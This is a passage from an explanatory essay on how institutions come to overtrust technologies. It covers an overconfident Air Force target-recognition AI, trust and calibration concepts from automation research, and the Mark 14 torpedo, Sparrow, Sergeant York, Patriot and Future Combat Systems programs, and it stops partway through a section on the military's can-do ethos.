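# What overpromised defense technologies teach about institutional trust in AI

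## What does it mean for an institution to trust a technology too much?

An institution trusts a technology too much when it depends on it more heavily than the technology's performance in use justifies. Many past examples come from armed forces, because they buy complicated systems in peacetime and may wait many years for a war to show how well they work. Institutions inside and outside the armed forces now face the same question about how far to trust artificial intelligence (AI).

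A US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program shows how an institution could come to trust a technology too much. The program's confidence scores put its success rate at about 90 percent, but its observed success rate was about 25 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, disclosed the figures in 2021, and Defense One reported them in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had done well with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, but it did badly with data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The gap did no damage in a test, but a unit that acted on the scores would have been wrong about three times in four while expecting to be wrong about one time in ten.

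### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers on automation distinguish trusting a machine from relying on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on engineering, psychology and organizational research, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or mechanical, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior of letting a decision or action depend on a system's output. Lee and See connect the two using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about a thing shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

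Circumstances often keep people's reliance on a system from matching their trust in it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, a paper written for weapons testers, point out that an operator with too much information to process may rely on a machine without much trusting it, because the workload leaves no alternative. Asking people whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to learn how far they rely on it.

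Trust is harder to define for an institution than for a person, because it is not obvious what the attitude of an army or a ministry would be. An institution's conduct is easier to observe, including the contracts it signs, the uses it authorizes, and the number of people it keeps to check the machine. So it makes sense to define overtrust as relying on a system more than its performance in actual use justifies. Lee and See, by contrast, define it as an attitude, trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and expect it to lead to misuse. Undertrust is relying on a system less than its performance justifies. Calibrated reliance avoids both errors by rising and falling with the evidence on how a system performs at a given task.

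Suppose a recognition program examines 100 images, gives every answer a confidence score of 90 percent, and is right on 60. A well-calibrated program would have been right on about 90. An analyst who takes the scores at face value expects 10 errors and gets 40. Bad luck does not explain the gap, because a program that was really right nine times in ten would seldom get fewer than 84 of 100 independent cases right. The 60 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy of about 50 to 70 percent, and even that range holds only for images like those in the sample.

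Calibration differs from accuracy. A program that gave every answer a confidence score of 60 percent, and was right 60 percent of the time, would make as many mistakes as an overconfident program with the same accuracy, but its users would know how much checking to do.

Suppose that 50 of the images show clear air and 50 show haze, and that the program gets 45 of the clear ones right and 15 of the hazy ones. The total is still 60, but the score of 90 percent is correct in clear air and 60 points too high in haze. An analyst who marks every answer down to 60 percent is right on average but wrong in both kinds of weather. This analyst lacks what Lee and See call *resolution* and *specificity*. Resolution is the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or follows changes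 in its capability from one moment or situation to the next. An institution that asks only for a single success rate will lack both as well.

### Failure modes and the operating envelope

The errors in haze are an example of a failure mode, a particular way a system goes wrong, including the cause and the effect. Two systems with the same error rate can have very different failure modes, which determine what users can do about the errors. When 35 of 40 errors fall in haze, users can avoid those 35 by not using the program in haze. If the 40 errors were spread at random across all 100 images, users would have to check every image to catch them. In the Air Force test, the cause was a change in viewing angle, and the effect was a wrong identification with a high score. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls this kind of weakness brittleness, meaning that an algorithm works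 within a narrow set of assumptions and cannot adapt to conditions outside them.

A system's operating envelope is the range of tasks and conditions for which there is evidence that it works. If a designer intends a system for all weather but nobody has tried it in haze, then haze lies outside the envelope. The system might work in haze, but an institution that uses it there is gambling. Razin and Alexander recommend that testers establish a system's limits thoroughly, that trainers teach those limits to operators, and that use begin with small or low-risk tasks. They add that the limits of AI systems are hard to find, because their size and complexity can hide unexpected behavior until the complete system is tested, and perhaps even after that. The envelope may also move, since a system that keeps learning changes, and so does the world its training data came from.

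Refusing to use a machine is not always prudent, because within its envelope it may do better than a person. Suppose the analyst, working alone, correctly identifies 35 of the 50 clear images and 25 of the 50 hazy ones. Relying on the program for the hazy images would then lose ten correct identifications, as would ignoring it for the clear ones.

Lee and See describe cases of both overtrust and undertrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of the benefit. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which a pilot turned off an AI assistant in the cockpit before it could help. It is now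 impossible to know whether it would have helped. This is the usual problem with undertrust, because a missed benefit leaves no accident to investigate.

Undertrust can begin early. Razin and Alexander report that users do not come to trust a system if its performance is below a threshold of between 70 and 85 percent, depending on the task. People may therefore not use a program that is right 60 percent of the time, even if they do worse without it. Razin and Alexander also describe contagion, in which the failure of one function lowers trust in unrelated functions.

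### The buyer and the operator

The analyst in the example judges one image at a time, but someone else decided to buy the program. When an institution buys a system or authorizes its use, it forms a belief about how the system will perform over thousands of uses, in conditions that nobody can fully foresee. Contracts, training and procedures are then built around that belief, and they are slow to change. An operator judges a single output, sometimes in seconds, and may have other information that contradicts it. The two judgments rest on different evidence, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

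*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) attributes the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX to misplaced trust at several levels. Boeing trusted the new flight-control software because earlier software of the kind had been reliable, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, trusted Boeing's certification. A bad reading from a sensor that measures the angle between wing and airflow then led the software to put the aircraft into repeated dives. The pilots were hardly complacent and struggled to regain control on both flights, but everyone on board died. The software was not AI, as the paper acknowledges, but the case shows that a skeptical operator cannot always correct an institution's mistake.

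A crew that learns to double-check an oversold system may avoid accidents, but the service has still paid for, and made war plans around, a capability it does not have. It may not even find out that the capability is missing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the Patriot air-defense missile's performance in the 1991 Gulf War. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a kill in only about 9 percent of engagements, with too little data to settle the rest.

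Cars with driver assistance illustrate the reverse case, in which a correct statement of a system's limits does little good because the people at the controls do not act on it. Tesla rightly tells drivers who use its Autopilot system to keep their eyes on the road, but Christianson and colleagues describe videos of drivers asleep at the wheel and of one stunt with a dog in the driver's seat. Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Still, a maker who can foresee such behavior arguably ought to design for it, as a report for the US road-safety regulator recommended.

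The two judgments influence each other. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Soldiers who receive an approved weapon have a similar reason to assume that somebody has checked it. If the institution approved the weapon on poor evidence, soldiers who rely on that approval will trust the weapon too much as well.

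### Two kinds of test

Good evidence before a war has to come mainly from tests, and US weapon programs use two principal kinds. Contractors and government engineers run developmental tests while the design is still changing, to find faults and check the system against its specifications. Operational tests come later. Title 10 of the US Code defines them as field tests under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. A weapon is effective if a unit can carry out its mission with it, and suitable if ordinary troops can operate it and keep it running. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) also lists live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is.

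A system can pass every developmental test and still fail in operation, even if everyone involved is honest. The recognition program from the example would meet a 90 percent accuracy specification if either the specification or the test images left out haze. Skilled engineers may also get results from a machine that a tired crew cannot. Or the specification may describe the wrong task. Razin and Alexander give the example of a system that is 93 percent accurate at something other than what its operator needs. They also note that vendors and contractors have an interest in maximizing trust, whereas a tester's job is to find out how much trust the system deserves.

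### How a US weapon program runs

The US Department of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) uses "DoW", though GAO keeps the older name. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major defense acquisition programs, which are the department's most expensive projects.

A major defense program grows out of research, in which laboratories show that a principle works and build early versions of the critical technologies. In development, a contractor turns those technologies into a complete design, and developmental tests expose its faults. Next, in low-rate initial production, the factory builds a limited number of units, which troops traditionally use for the initial operational test. Finally, in full-rate production, the Defense Department buys in quantity. According to GAO, major programs now take an average of more than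 12 years from their start to deliver an initial capability. The people who made the first promises have therefore often moved on before the field results arrive.

A program office in one of the military departments manages the work, including its schedule and budget, while the contractor designs and builds the system. The office's program manager now reports to a portfolio acquisition executive, a senior official responsible for a group of programs. Congress created that post in its latest annual defense policy law, as Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) explains. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own organizations to conduct the operational tests.

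The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, and the director's office (both called DOT&E) oversee those tests. The president appoints the director with the consent of the Senate and without regard to political affiliation, and must give Congress the reasons for any removal. DOT&E approves the operational test plans of major programs. Before such a program goes beyond low-rate production, DOT&E must also report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective, suitable and survivable in combat, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016). Other officials make the production decision, informed by the report. Congress approves the funding and writes the acquisition laws, and GAO audits the results for it.

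Since many officials consider 12 years far too long, the department also has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition (MTA). It has separate paths for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, each meant to take no more than five years, and it skips some of the usual steps. GAO counted 23 large programs on it in 2026, with planned spending of at least $49 billion. DOT&E has overseen some MTA programs, but Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the route is outside its formal mandate. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) asks whether an explicit requirement is needed. Without that requirement, a weapon can reach troops by the faster route with no independent report to Congress on whether it works.

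## How far did weapons fall short of what was claimed for them?

Four American weapons that went to war or entered production between 1941 and 1991 fell well short of what their makers or buyers had promised. The Mark 14 torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep and often failed to explode. The Sparrow missile succeeded in 57 percent of tests of newly made missiles but in 13 percent of combat firings. The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun met most of its contract specifications but could not adequately protect the troops it accompanied. President George H. W. Bush credited the Patriot missile with 41 intercepts in 42 engagements, but GAO later found strong evidence of a kill in only a small share of engagements. The figures are not directly comparable because each service counted success in its own way, and most of the dispute over Patriot is about how to count.

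### The Mark 14 torpedo

When the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, its submarines' newest torpedo was the Mark 14. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which developed and supplied the torpedo, expected most from a secret part, the Mark 6 exploder. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, and the exploder was designed to sense that distortion and set off the warhead as the torpedo passed beneath a ship. The bureau thought an explosion there would do more damage than one against the side, because a ship's bottom has no armor. The Mark 6 also had a contact mechanism to set off the warhead if the torpedo struck the hull.

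The evidence for the magnetic feature was thin. *Torpedoes*, a chapter in Buford Rowland and William Boyd's history of the bureau, describes extensive trials at the Navy's torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, but hardly any with a live warhead. In May 1926 a torpedo with the magnetic exploder sank an old submarine, and the Navy never repeated such a test before the war. *Torpedoes* reports that the first shot sank the submarine, but the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* counts two live shots, one of which ran under the keel without exploding.

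Practice firings did not make up for this because, as the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* points out, they tested neither the warhead nor the exploder. Crews fitted the torpedo with an exercise head full of liquid, which it expelled at the end of its run so that it would float and they could recover it. They also set it to pass beneath the target ship, to avoid damaging the ship or the torpedo, and nobody checked how far beneath the ship it had gone.

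Staff at Newport relied on a recorder inside the torpedo to measure depth. Both the recorder and the depth control sensed water pressure, and both sat where it differed from the pressure at the torpedo's true depth, so their readings matched but were wrong. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets as an independent check, but nets drift in a current, and when the holes and the recorder showed different depths, the staff believed the recorder. Meanwhile the bureau had raised the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds. The exercise heads no longer matched the heavier warheads, so practice torpedoes handled differently from the ones crews would fire in war.

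A warning came in 1938, when half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California malfunctioned. Many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The bureau's investigator blamed the failures mainly on poor maintenance and rough handling.

During World War II, American submarine captains reported that torpedoes were passing under their targets without exploding. On June 20, 1942, Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Australia, had his crews hang a fishing net at Albany and fire Mark 14 torpedoes through it. The holes showed that the torpedoes were running 10 to 11 feet deeper than set. The Naval Submarine League notes that Lockwood risked his career by testing the torpedo without the Bureau of Ordnance's specific approval. After further net firings, the Navy officially told its forces on August 1 that the torpedoes ran 10 feet too deep, and crews could then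 correct for the error by changing the depth setting.

Correcting the torpedoes' depth revealed a fault in their magnetic exploder. When torpedoes ran far below a ship, the exploder was often too far from the hull to work. At the right depth, a torpedo entered the ship's magnetic field some way from its side, and the exploder might fire as much as 50 feet too soon. Submariners thought that about 10 percent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the bureau estimated from combat reports that no more than 2 percent did. Nobody could settle which figure was right, because a premature explosion looks much like a hit through a periscope. Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, eventually ordered his submarines and destroyers to disconnect the magnetic feature. *Torpedoes* dates the order to July 24, 1943, and NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, dates it to June.

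That left the contact mechanism, which was also faulty. Its firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. When the torpedo hit a ship hard and squarely, the pin jammed against its guides and struck the primer too weakly or too late. Glancing hits were gentler, so a perfectly aimed shot was more likely to fail than a poor one. Newport had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but the torpedoes later became faster and hit too hard for the spring to compensate.

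Official statistics undercounted the duds. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported over 600 hits and only nine contact-exploder failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. Those figures relied on what captains could see, and the captains made 40 percent of their attacks at periscope depth between seven in the evening and six in the morning. The failures became harder to dismiss after July 24, 1943, when the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker and claimed 12 hits. Only the first two salvos exploded. The tanker was motionless by then, but it stayed afloat, and the captain brought his last torpedo home for inspection.

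Lockwood, now at Pearl Harbor, had torpedoes fired into a cliff and inert warheads dropped onto steel plates. The bureau ran its own trials in Chesapeake Bay, firing at armor plates suspended in the water. Both found that the pin failed in direct impacts. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3* adds that captains reduced the number of duds in the meantime by aiming for oblique hits. The lasting repair combined a lighter pin, which was the submariners' idea, with the bureau's stronger spring. By January 1944, two years into the war, the torpedo worked well almost everywhere.

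Zimmerman (2013) quotes the historian Clay Blair, who wrote that the field discovered and fixed every defect "over the stubborn opposition of the Bureau of Ordnance." That seems fair for the depth error, which the bureau had been warned about for years. It is too simple for the duds, because the bureau had recommended a stronger spring before the end of 1942, though it was too busy with other faults to see how serious the problem was. The bureau's own chief, Admiral William Blandy, was also harsh, writing that nobody at the bureau or Newport had apparently questioned the design's inadequacy. He ordered that in future the Navy adopt no torpedo device until it had passed tests as close as possible to battle conditions.

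### The Sparrow missile

The Sparrow, a radar-guided missile carried by the F-4 Phantom fighter, was supposed to destroy enemy aircraft in any weather, from any direction and at longer range than the simpler heat-seeking Sidewinder. Its designers had in mind a large bomber flying high and straight, but over Vietnam its targets were small fighters that turned hard at low altitude.

By 1968 the Navy and the Air Force had both studied their missiles' poor results several times, and the studies kept making the same recommendations. The Navy then had Captain Frank Ault examine every stage from factory to firing. The resulting *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (Naval Air Systems Command, 1969) is usually called the Ault Report. It covers almost 600 missiles of all types, fired between June 1965 and September 1968, and estimates about one kill for every ten attempts to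 fire. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* puts the number of engagements at nearly 360.

Newly made Sparrow missiles succeeded in 57 percent of tests, the closest figure in the report to a prediction. The success rate was 23 percent for firings by fleet squadrons in the United States and 13 percent in combat. Ault's team broke each rate down into the steps required for a successful firing.

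| Step | New missiles in tests | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's missile control system works | 0.87 | 0.57 | not known separately |
| Missile itself works | 0.82 | 0.65 | not known separately |
| Both of these | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Motor fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew uses the missile correctly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuze works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Whole sequence succeeds | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

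Each total is the product of the steps above it. In combat, 0.34 × 0.75 × 0.68 × 0.74 comes to about 0.13, or 13 percent. The total is this low because four moderately unreliable steps had to succeed in a row. Even if crews had never made a mistake, the combat figure would have risen only to about 19 percent.

Most of the fall occurred in firings at home, with no enemy present. Moving from new missiles on test aircraft to older missiles on ordinary squadron aircraft was enough to cut the rate from 57 to 23 percent. War added two more big losses. The motor failed to fire in a quarter of attempts, which the report attributes mainly to adapting a missile designed for rail launch to a launcher that ejected it from the aircraft. Crews also made many more errors, often firing when the target was outside the zone in which the missile could reach it. The F-4's computer could not show that zone correctly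 for a turning target at low altitude, so pilots had to judge it by eye. In practice fights on an instrumented range in California, experienced fighter pilots took about half of their simulated shots outside the zone.

Problems with maintenance and handling made matters worse. The newer F-4's missile control system failed every five to ten hours, and its built-in test traced a fault to a replaceable part only 18 percent of the time. Guidance units sent for repair took nine months or more to return to the Pacific. Sailors often loaded missiles with the same crews and the same care as bombs, and according to the report, missiles handled this way frequently performed poorly.

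Ault's team admitted that there was no single fix. It recommended that the Navy stop redesigning the missile for a while and work on making it reliable, build instrumented ranges for practice fights, and give every pilot missiles to fire in training. It also backed an advanced school for fighter crews, which became TOPGUN. None of this turned the Sparrow into a good dogfighting missile, and the team reported that only a new design could be one. CSBA's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield* gives hit rates of 8 percent for the war's early bombing campaign (27 hits in 340 launches), 11 percent for 1972 and 1973, and 51 percent for a newer version in the 1991 Gulf War. By that count, the missile took more than 20 years to come near the figure that new Sparrows had reached in tests in the 1960s.

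### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was a pair of radar-directed 40-millimeter guns on a tank chassis. The Army wanted it to protect tanks and infantry from helicopters and low-flying aircraft, and planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion. The Army also promised to field the weapon quickly by combining a chassis, a radar and guns that already existed. It expected to have the weapon in service about six and a half years after starting the program in 1977. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) found that seven other large Army programs had averaged nearly 12 years.

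To save time, the Army put off much of the testing until after production had begun. Its contract with Ford Aerospace tied the options to buy more guns to calendar dates rather than test results. The individual parts were proven, but nobody had yet shown that they worked together. The first prototypes arrived so immature that the Army canceled a planned 30-day demonstration, and a check test in late 1981 and early 1982 did not show that Ford had fixed the faults. The Army exercised the first production option in May 1982 anyway.

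Congress learned little of this from the summary sheets that the Pentagon sent it. Henry Connor, a GAO official, gave the Senate an example in 1984. Testers had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles in one test of the gun's durability and reliability. Connor (1984) testified that they fired about 3,600 rounds, or 24 percent of the plan, and that frequent breakdowns kept the gun to less than 300 miles, under 8 percent. In the sheet for Congress, the Pentagon reported only that there had been fewer events than planned, which was true but left out the breakdowns.

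The fullest tests came in 1985. In a developmental test, the gun met or exceeded 141 of the 163 contract specifications that the Army checked, or 87 percent. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 it missed particularly significant. The system that turned and aimed the guns ran for 36 hours between failures, against a requirement of 260. The gun as a whole ran for about 21 hours, against a requirement of 37.

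The operational test pitted the Sergeant York gun against aircraft in simulated combat. The Army had decided in advance that friendly losses to air attack should be 27 to 36 percent lower with the Sergeant York than with the older Vulcan gun. Three Army bodies drew different conclusions from the results.

The Army's experimentation center thought the 51 valid trials were too few and too varied to support a firm result. It gave more weight to the roughly 1,200 occasions on which the gun could have engaged an aircraft, though occasions within one trial are hardly independent, and concluded that the gun was ineffective. The Army's operational test agency analyzed whole trials instead, excluding those in which it judged that the aircraft posed no threat. The gun met the standard in the remaining trials, though the agency acknowledged the standard's limits. The office of the Secretary of the Army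 found the gun significantly better than the Vulcan and did not mention those limits. The Defense Department later disputed that this was a series of increasingly favorable assessments, saying that the first was never meant as a final report and that the last drew on additional and more valid results.

DOT&E, which Congress had created in 1983, examined the same data and found the gun somewhat better than the Vulcan but not good enough to protect the force. Its director, Jack Krings, told reporters, "As tested, the Sergeant York was not operationally effective," according to Time. Helicopters could hover and fire from beyond the gun's range. The gun was ready for use at most 64 percent of the time, against a requirement of 90 percent, and the Army's own test agency estimated 33 percent once it counted waits for parts and paperwork.

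Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted that verdict and canceled the program on August 27, 1985, after the Army had received 64 guns. "The system didn't work well enough. That's the simple fact," he said (*Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion*, Los Angeles Times, 1985).

People remember the gun mainly for more colorful stories than these. Some may be true, but the case against the gun does not depend on them. In the best known, its radar mistook the exhaust fan of a field latrine for a helicopter's blades. Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Down a Loser*, an editorial from the week of the cancellation, credits the story to unnamed congressional investigators and only presumes that the gun fired. GAO's report does not mention it. In another story, which Defense Media Network repeats without giving a source, the guns swung toward an audience of visiting dignitaries, who scrambled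 for cover. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984) called a test that Weinberger had ordered "phony" because the targets carried radar amplifiers. That charge is harder to judge, because testers may have a legitimate reason to strengthen a small drone's radar return if it stands in for a larger aircraft. GAO criticized the test Weinberger ordered in 1984 more soberly, saying that it lasted five days, that the conditions were not very realistic, and that the results were inconclusive.

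### Patriot against Scud missiles

On February 15, 1991, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush visited the Massachusetts factory where Raytheon made Patriot missiles. He told the workers that Patriot had engaged 42 Iraqi Scuds and intercepted 41 of them, a success rate of 98 percent. The Army had developed Patriot to shoot down aircraft and only later adapted it to hit ballistic missiles.

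At the time, the evidence that Patriots were stopping Scuds was largely crew reports and flashes in the night sky, which television showed around the world. A flash was weak evidence of a hit, because a Patriot explodes near its target and sprays fragments, and one that misses also destroys itself. Iraq had modified its Scuds to fly farther, which made them faster, and many broke up as they fell. A Patriot might therefore hit a piece of the missile's body while the warhead kept falling.

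After the war, the Army lowered its estimate of Patriot's success rate to about 80 percent in Saudi Arabia and 50 percent in Israel. It lowered these figures again in April 1992, to more than 70 and more than 40 percent, while a House subcommittee was examining the claims. An Army general told Congress that Bush had been right to speak of "intercepts" because the word meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky.

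By the time of GAO's review in September 1992, the Army had high confidence that Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead in about a quarter of engagements. GAO found the strongest kind of evidence in only 9 percent of engagements, such as a fallen Scud with holes from Patriot fragments, or radar data showing debris in the air just after a Patriot exploded. In the other high-confidence cases, the data showed at most that a Patriot had come close.

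The last column applies each rate to the 42 engagements in Bush's speech to show how much the count depends on the definition. It is only an illustration, because the later reviews covered the whole war.

| What counts as a success | Rate | Out of 42 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| A Patriot met a Scud in the air | 98% | 41 |
| The Army's 1992 estimate of successful engagements | over 40% in Israel, over 70% in Saudi Arabia | about 17 to 29 |
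| The Army has high confidence in a warhead kill | about 25% | 10 or 11 |
| Physical or radar evidence supports a kill | about 9% | about 4 |

The lowest rate is the share of engagements in which someone could show that Patriot had worked, so the actual success rate may have been higher. The rate also depends on the denominator. Crews often fired more than one Patriot at a Scud, so a rate per Patriot fired would be lower. A rate per engagement leaves out the February 25 attack in Dhahran, where a Scud killed 28 American soldiers after a clock error had kept the nearby battery from firing.

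Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the true rate was very low and possibly zero. He pointed out in the journal *International Security* that reported damage in Israel had not fallen after Patriot batteries began to defend its cities. He and a colleague, George Lewis, then reviewed news videos of the engagements. They saw Patriots explode behind or beside their targets, and warheads explode on the ground afterward, but found no clear case of a Patriot destroying a warhead.

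Raytheon and the Army objected that damage reports were a crude measure, since they depended on where each Scud fell and who counted the damage. They also argued that news video cannot show how close a Patriot came to a Scud, because an ordinary news camera takes about 30 pictures a second and a Scud travels more than the length of a city block between pictures. This is a good objection to measuring miss distances from the video, but it is weaker against the rest of the video evidence, because an ordinary camera can show a warhead exploding on the ground. A panel of physicists that later reviewed the dispute found no serious flaw in Lewis and Postol's method.

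Patriot's defenders could still argue that diverting a warhead from a city to an empty field is a success, and the Army did count some diverted Scuds that way. But confirming a diversion requires knowing where the Scud would otherwise have landed, and the Iraqi missiles were inaccurate and broke up unpredictably. The data that might have settled the matter do not exist, because the batteries in the Gulf lacked the high-speed cameras and the instruments for transmitting measurements from a missile in flight that test ranges have. The Army later fielded a different interceptor, the PAC-3, which destroys a warhead by colliding with it.

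### Common features and differences

In each case, people measured something convenient instead of what they needed to know. Newport measured the depth on its recorder, the Navy tested missiles fresh from the factory, the Army checked a list of specifications, and the crews in the Gulf counted flashes. Contract specifications are worth checking, because a gun that breaks down every 21 hours will also do badly in battle. But the Army could not learn from them that a helicopter might stay out of range.

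Missing tests explain only some of the trouble. The Mark 14 torpedo had far too few live firings. The Sparrow missile had plenty, and the firings in the United States already showed most of the decline in its performance. The Army's tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun eventually showed clearly enough how well it worked, but the Army's leaders read the results more favorably than their own experimentation center had. With Patriot, nobody had recorded the data needed to judge how well it worked. More testing would have helped the Mark 14 most, while the Sergeant York's results needed to be judged by someone outside the Army.

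Some faults were also easier to fix than others. Once the Navy accepted that its torpedoes ran deep, crews could correct the setting the same day, and a lighter pin fixed most of the duds. The Sparrow's losses had half a dozen causes, so no single repair could do much, and the Sergeant York's short range was part of its design.

A weapon that falls short of its promises may still be the best one available. American submarines sank about 5 million tons of enemy shipping with torpedoes during World War II. *Torpedoes* claims that even the faulty Mark 14 got better results than British or German torpedoes, though it acknowledges that the reported figures were too good. DOT&E agreed that the Sergeant York was better than the Vulcan, but Weinberger canceled it because the improvement was too small to justify the roughly $3 billion the Army still planned to spend.

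## Why did large institutions believe the promises?

Officials who backed overpromised weapons usually had some good evidence, wanted the weapon to work, and belonged to organizations that rewarded confidence more than doubt. None of this required them to lie, though some may have. Herbert Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) divides the causes into psychological, cultural and organizational ones. Lin, a Stanford researcher who once worked for the House Armed Services Committee, calls optimism excessive when people ignore or play down information that should have moderated their claims. By that definition, an outsider could in principle recognize excessive optimism before a program ends by looking at how its backers treat the evidence.

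### The planning fallacy

People who plan a project tend to imagine how it will go, pay little attention to how similar projects went, and so underestimate time, cost and risk. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. The US Army's Future Combat Systems (FCS) is a well-documented case, because the Army commissioned a study of the program after the Pentagon canceled it in 2009. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012) describes it as the largest acquisition program the Army had ever planned. The Army wanted to equip whole brigades with new vehicles, drones, robots and sensors, all connected by a wireless network.

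The vehicles had to be light enough to fly in a C-130 transport plane, so they would carry much less armor than a tank. Their crews would survive by using the network to find the enemy first. The plan depended on air transport and near-real-time intelligence, and RAND found that these two capabilities had the weakest technical support. The Army eventually set the weight limit at 19 tons (38,000 pounds), although specialists had warned four times against a limit that high.

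| Date | Who gave the warning | What they told the Army |
|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | Military transport engineers | An armored C-130 with normal reserve fuel can carry at most 34,000 pounds |
| August 2002 | Military transport engineers | Combat vehicles get heavier over the years, so planners should allow for 25 percent growth |
| September 2002 | The program's main contractor | For flights of at least 1,000 nautical miles, a vehicle should weigh no more than 27,400 or 30,400 pounds, depending on where the plane can refuel |
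| April 2003 | Military transport engineers | The vehicles will weigh at least 45,000 pounds even when partly disassembled, which is too heavy for a C-130 |

The Army required a flight of only 250 nautical miles, but the contractor had assumed a longer one. The August warning was harder to answer because it was based on the weight of Army vehicles since 1970. If a 38,000-pound vehicle grew by only 12.5 percent, it would weigh 42,750 pounds, and a C-130 could carry it just 30 nautical miles in ideal conditions. If it grew by 25 percent, the plane could not carry it at all. The Army had the record of its earlier vehicles, yet it set a limit that made sense only if this one did not gain weight as they had.

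Some officials saw the weight limit as a way to force designers to think about lighter vehicles, whether or not anyone could meet it. But other parts of the plan, such as flying armored units around a battlefield, came to depend on vehicles meeting it.

The cost forecasts were no better. The Army's first estimate was $92 billion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated*. By 2006 the estimate had risen to $160.7 billion, which GAO considered an improvement because it reflected a more realistic schedule and scope. The Army had spent about $18 billion on research and development when the program ended. Lin puts the total at $19 billion or more, and the Lexington Institute, a think tank, cites $19.9 billion, including the fees for ending the contract.

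### Motivated reasoning

People also hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard than welcome evidence, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning. Lin borrows the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description of it: people ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. A single good result is enough to answer yes to the first question, and a single flaw in a study is enough to answer no to the second. People can therefore examine a great deal of evidence and still keep their original belief.

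The Army first held war games to find problems with the FCS concept, but officials later treated them as proof that it worked. War games cannot provide such proof, because the organizers have to assume how well the imaginary equipment performs. The Army was less receptive to unwelcome evidence. In 2005 a reviewer from the Defense Intelligence Agency objected that the program's requirements seemed to assume that a force able to find tanks could also find insurgents hiding among civilians. The Army was fighting such insurgents in Iraq at the time. The office that wrote the requirements replied that the review covered only the key performance measures, and denied making the assumption.

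RAND suggests that the experts' reviews may have come too late, that the requirements may already have been too rigid, or that the experts may have had too little influence, and it thinks all three probably contributed. It does not diagnose motivated reasoning, and any of these problems could have led officials to disregard good advice even if nobody's wishes had distorted their judgment.

Lin also uses motivated reasoning to explain the "fallacy of the last move," the belief that a new weapon will bring a lasting advantage because the enemy will have no answer to it. In the early 1970s the United States began to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. American officials assumed it would take a generation for anyone to match their skill at making warheads small. The Soviet Union soon built its own version, and because its missiles could lift more, each could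 carry more warheads than an American one. Each side could now destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis.

### The can-do ethos

Lin's cultural explanation is that the US military prizes determination to complete the mission whatever the obstacles. That is valuable in battle, but it can lead people to treat a physical limit as one more obstacle. In Texas National Security Review's *New Tech, Old Traps*, an interview about the article, Lin recalls generals who wondered why a single satellite in low orbit could not watch one place permanently.

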